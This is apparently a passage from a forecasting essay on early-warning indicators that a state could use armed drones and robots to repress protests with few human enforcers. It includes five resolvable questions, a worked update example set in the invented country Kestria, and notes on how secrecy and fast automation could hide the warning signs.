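1. Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will any UN member state bring into force a law, decree or regulation that allows its police or internal security forces to use a weapon that selects and fires at people inside the country without a person approving each use? *Resolution source:* the text in the state's official gazette or on a government website. Drafts and leaked rules do not count.

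2. Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will any single Chinese public-security body award at least two contracts, at least six months apart and worth at least 5 million yuan each, for ammunition, spare parts or maintenance for armed drones or ground robots? *Resolution source:* award notices on the China Government Procurement Network. Less-lethal weapons count.

3. On 31 December 2029, will the authorised strength of Russia's interior ministry be at least 10 per cent lower than on 31 December 2026? *Resolution source:* presidential decrees on Russia's official legal information portal. Posts transferred to another agency do not count as cuts.

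4. Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will a weapon carried by an uncrewed drone or ground robot under the control of a state's police or armed forces kill at least one person at a protest on that state's territory? *Resolution source:* a report by the UN human rights office, Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch, published by 30 June 2029. Strikes on armed groups do not count.

5. Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will a state use armed drones or ground robots to clear at least 10,000 protesters from a street or square, and keep it clear for 24 hours, with fewer than 200 police, soldiers, operators and support staff within one kilometre? *Resolution source:* estimates of both numbers from at least two of the Associated Press, AFP and Reuters, published within 90 days.

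The Russian question uses authorised posts because unfilled jobs would otherwise look like deliberate cuts. The fifth question would provide the strongest evidence but is the least likely to get a positive answer, partly because reporters rarely get to count a government's reserves. A negative answer would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

Forecasters can check a question's wording against past events before they use it. In October 2025, Myanmar's army dropped bombs from a motorised paraglider on a protest against the junta, killing at least 20 people. A person flew the paraglider, so the word "uncrewed" excludes the attack from the fourth question. Explosive drones in Haiti have killed far more people, but the exclusion for armed groups rules out those strikes too.

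A badly worded question can resolve wrongly in either direction. Dubai has promised that robots will make up a quarter of its police by 2030, and an obvious question is whether they will. Suppose the force has 15,000 officers and buys 5,000 wheeled information kiosks that it calls robots. Robots are then 5,000 of 20,000, and the question resolves yes, although every officer still has a job. If 2,000 capable robots instead allow the force to cut its officers to 9,000, robots are only 18 per cent of the total, and the question resolves no, although machines have replaced 40 per cent of the officers. A better question would ask whether the number of serving officers had fallen by a stated percentage between two dates, and would be void if the police published no figures.

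### Five years in an invented country

Kestria is an invented autocracy with 200,000 enforcers. At the end of 2026 a forecaster gives it a 2 per cent chance of being able to do without most of them by the end of 2036, and then updates the forecast each year.

| Year | What the forecaster learns | Ratio applied | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Kestria stations 300 armed robots with its riot police | 6 | 11% |
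| 2028 | It signs a maintenance contract for the same robots | 1.2 | 13% |
| 2029 | Official figures show 30 per cent fewer riot police | 2 | 23% |
| 2030 | The missing officers turn out to be in a new presidential guard, and clearing a march takes more officers than before the robots arrived | Cancel the 2, then apply 0.5 | 7% |
| 2031 | After a software update, police clear a similar march with far fewer officers | 8 | 37% |

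The 2029 reading is a false alarm because the forecaster mistook a transfer between forces for a cut. Once the forecaster learns of the transfer, they should remove the factor of 2 entirely, since there was no cut to explain.

The second discovery in 2030 is evidence against dispensability. In 2026, before Kestria had the robots, 8,000 officers cleared a march of 50,000 people. In 2030 the police use 9,000 officers alongside robots for a march of the same size. In 2031 they use 3,000, and journalists find no reserves nearby. If the forecaster decides that the software update has made the 2030 result obsolete and drops it, the final probability is 54 per cent rather than 37. Careful forecasters could reasonably choose different figures.

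Neither figure means that Kestria can now repress people without human enforcers. Its police still sent 3,000 officers, and nobody knows what the robots would have done without them. But the forecast has risen sharply at a time when the robots are already on the streets and the supplier has trained their crews.

The false alarm may also have made officials less willing to listen. Grabo describes a US warning report that predicted a North Vietnamese offensive in Laos for eight straight weeks in 1969. Its editors still thought the prediction was right, but they dropped it because readers had begun to question it. The offensive came in February 1970. The Kestrian forecaster would do better to publish the reason for each change, so readers can see that the 2031 figure does not rest on the mistaken reading from 2029.

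### Secrecy and very fast automation

In the earlier example, forecasters learned of a purchase from published accounts 18 months after it happened, which left 18 months of warning. If secrecy delayed publication by another year, six months would remain. If faster automation cut the time between the purchase and the change from three years to one, forecasters who relied on published accounts would learn of the purchase six months after the change, even without extra secrecy.

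Automation may make secrecy easier. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid AI companies from retaining data, and that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check how governments use AI. Machines also replace people who might have become witnesses. Much of what outsiders know about enforcement in Xinjiang and the last days of Bangladesh's government came from participants or people close to them. A unit of 50 operators has fewer people who might talk than a force of 5,000, so the table's most informative indicator, the number of people needed in contested operations, would become harder to observe as it fell.

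A very fast transition could also bypass several indicators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility that a group outside the state could build an automated military from scratch. Such a force would have no soldiers to dismiss and no old privileges to cut, so headcounts and patronage would give no warning. A government might also arm robots it already owned for border patrols or deliveries. If that took only a software update and a standard mount, an apparently harmless fleet could become usable for repression within weeks.

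Forecasters could count machines that a state could quickly arm as well as those already armed, and track factory capacity as well as deliveries. They would also need to update much more often than once a year, and AI could help with this. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI research agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. A similar system could check tenders, job advertisements and protest footage in many countries every week, but only where governments still published the tenders and people could still upload the footage.
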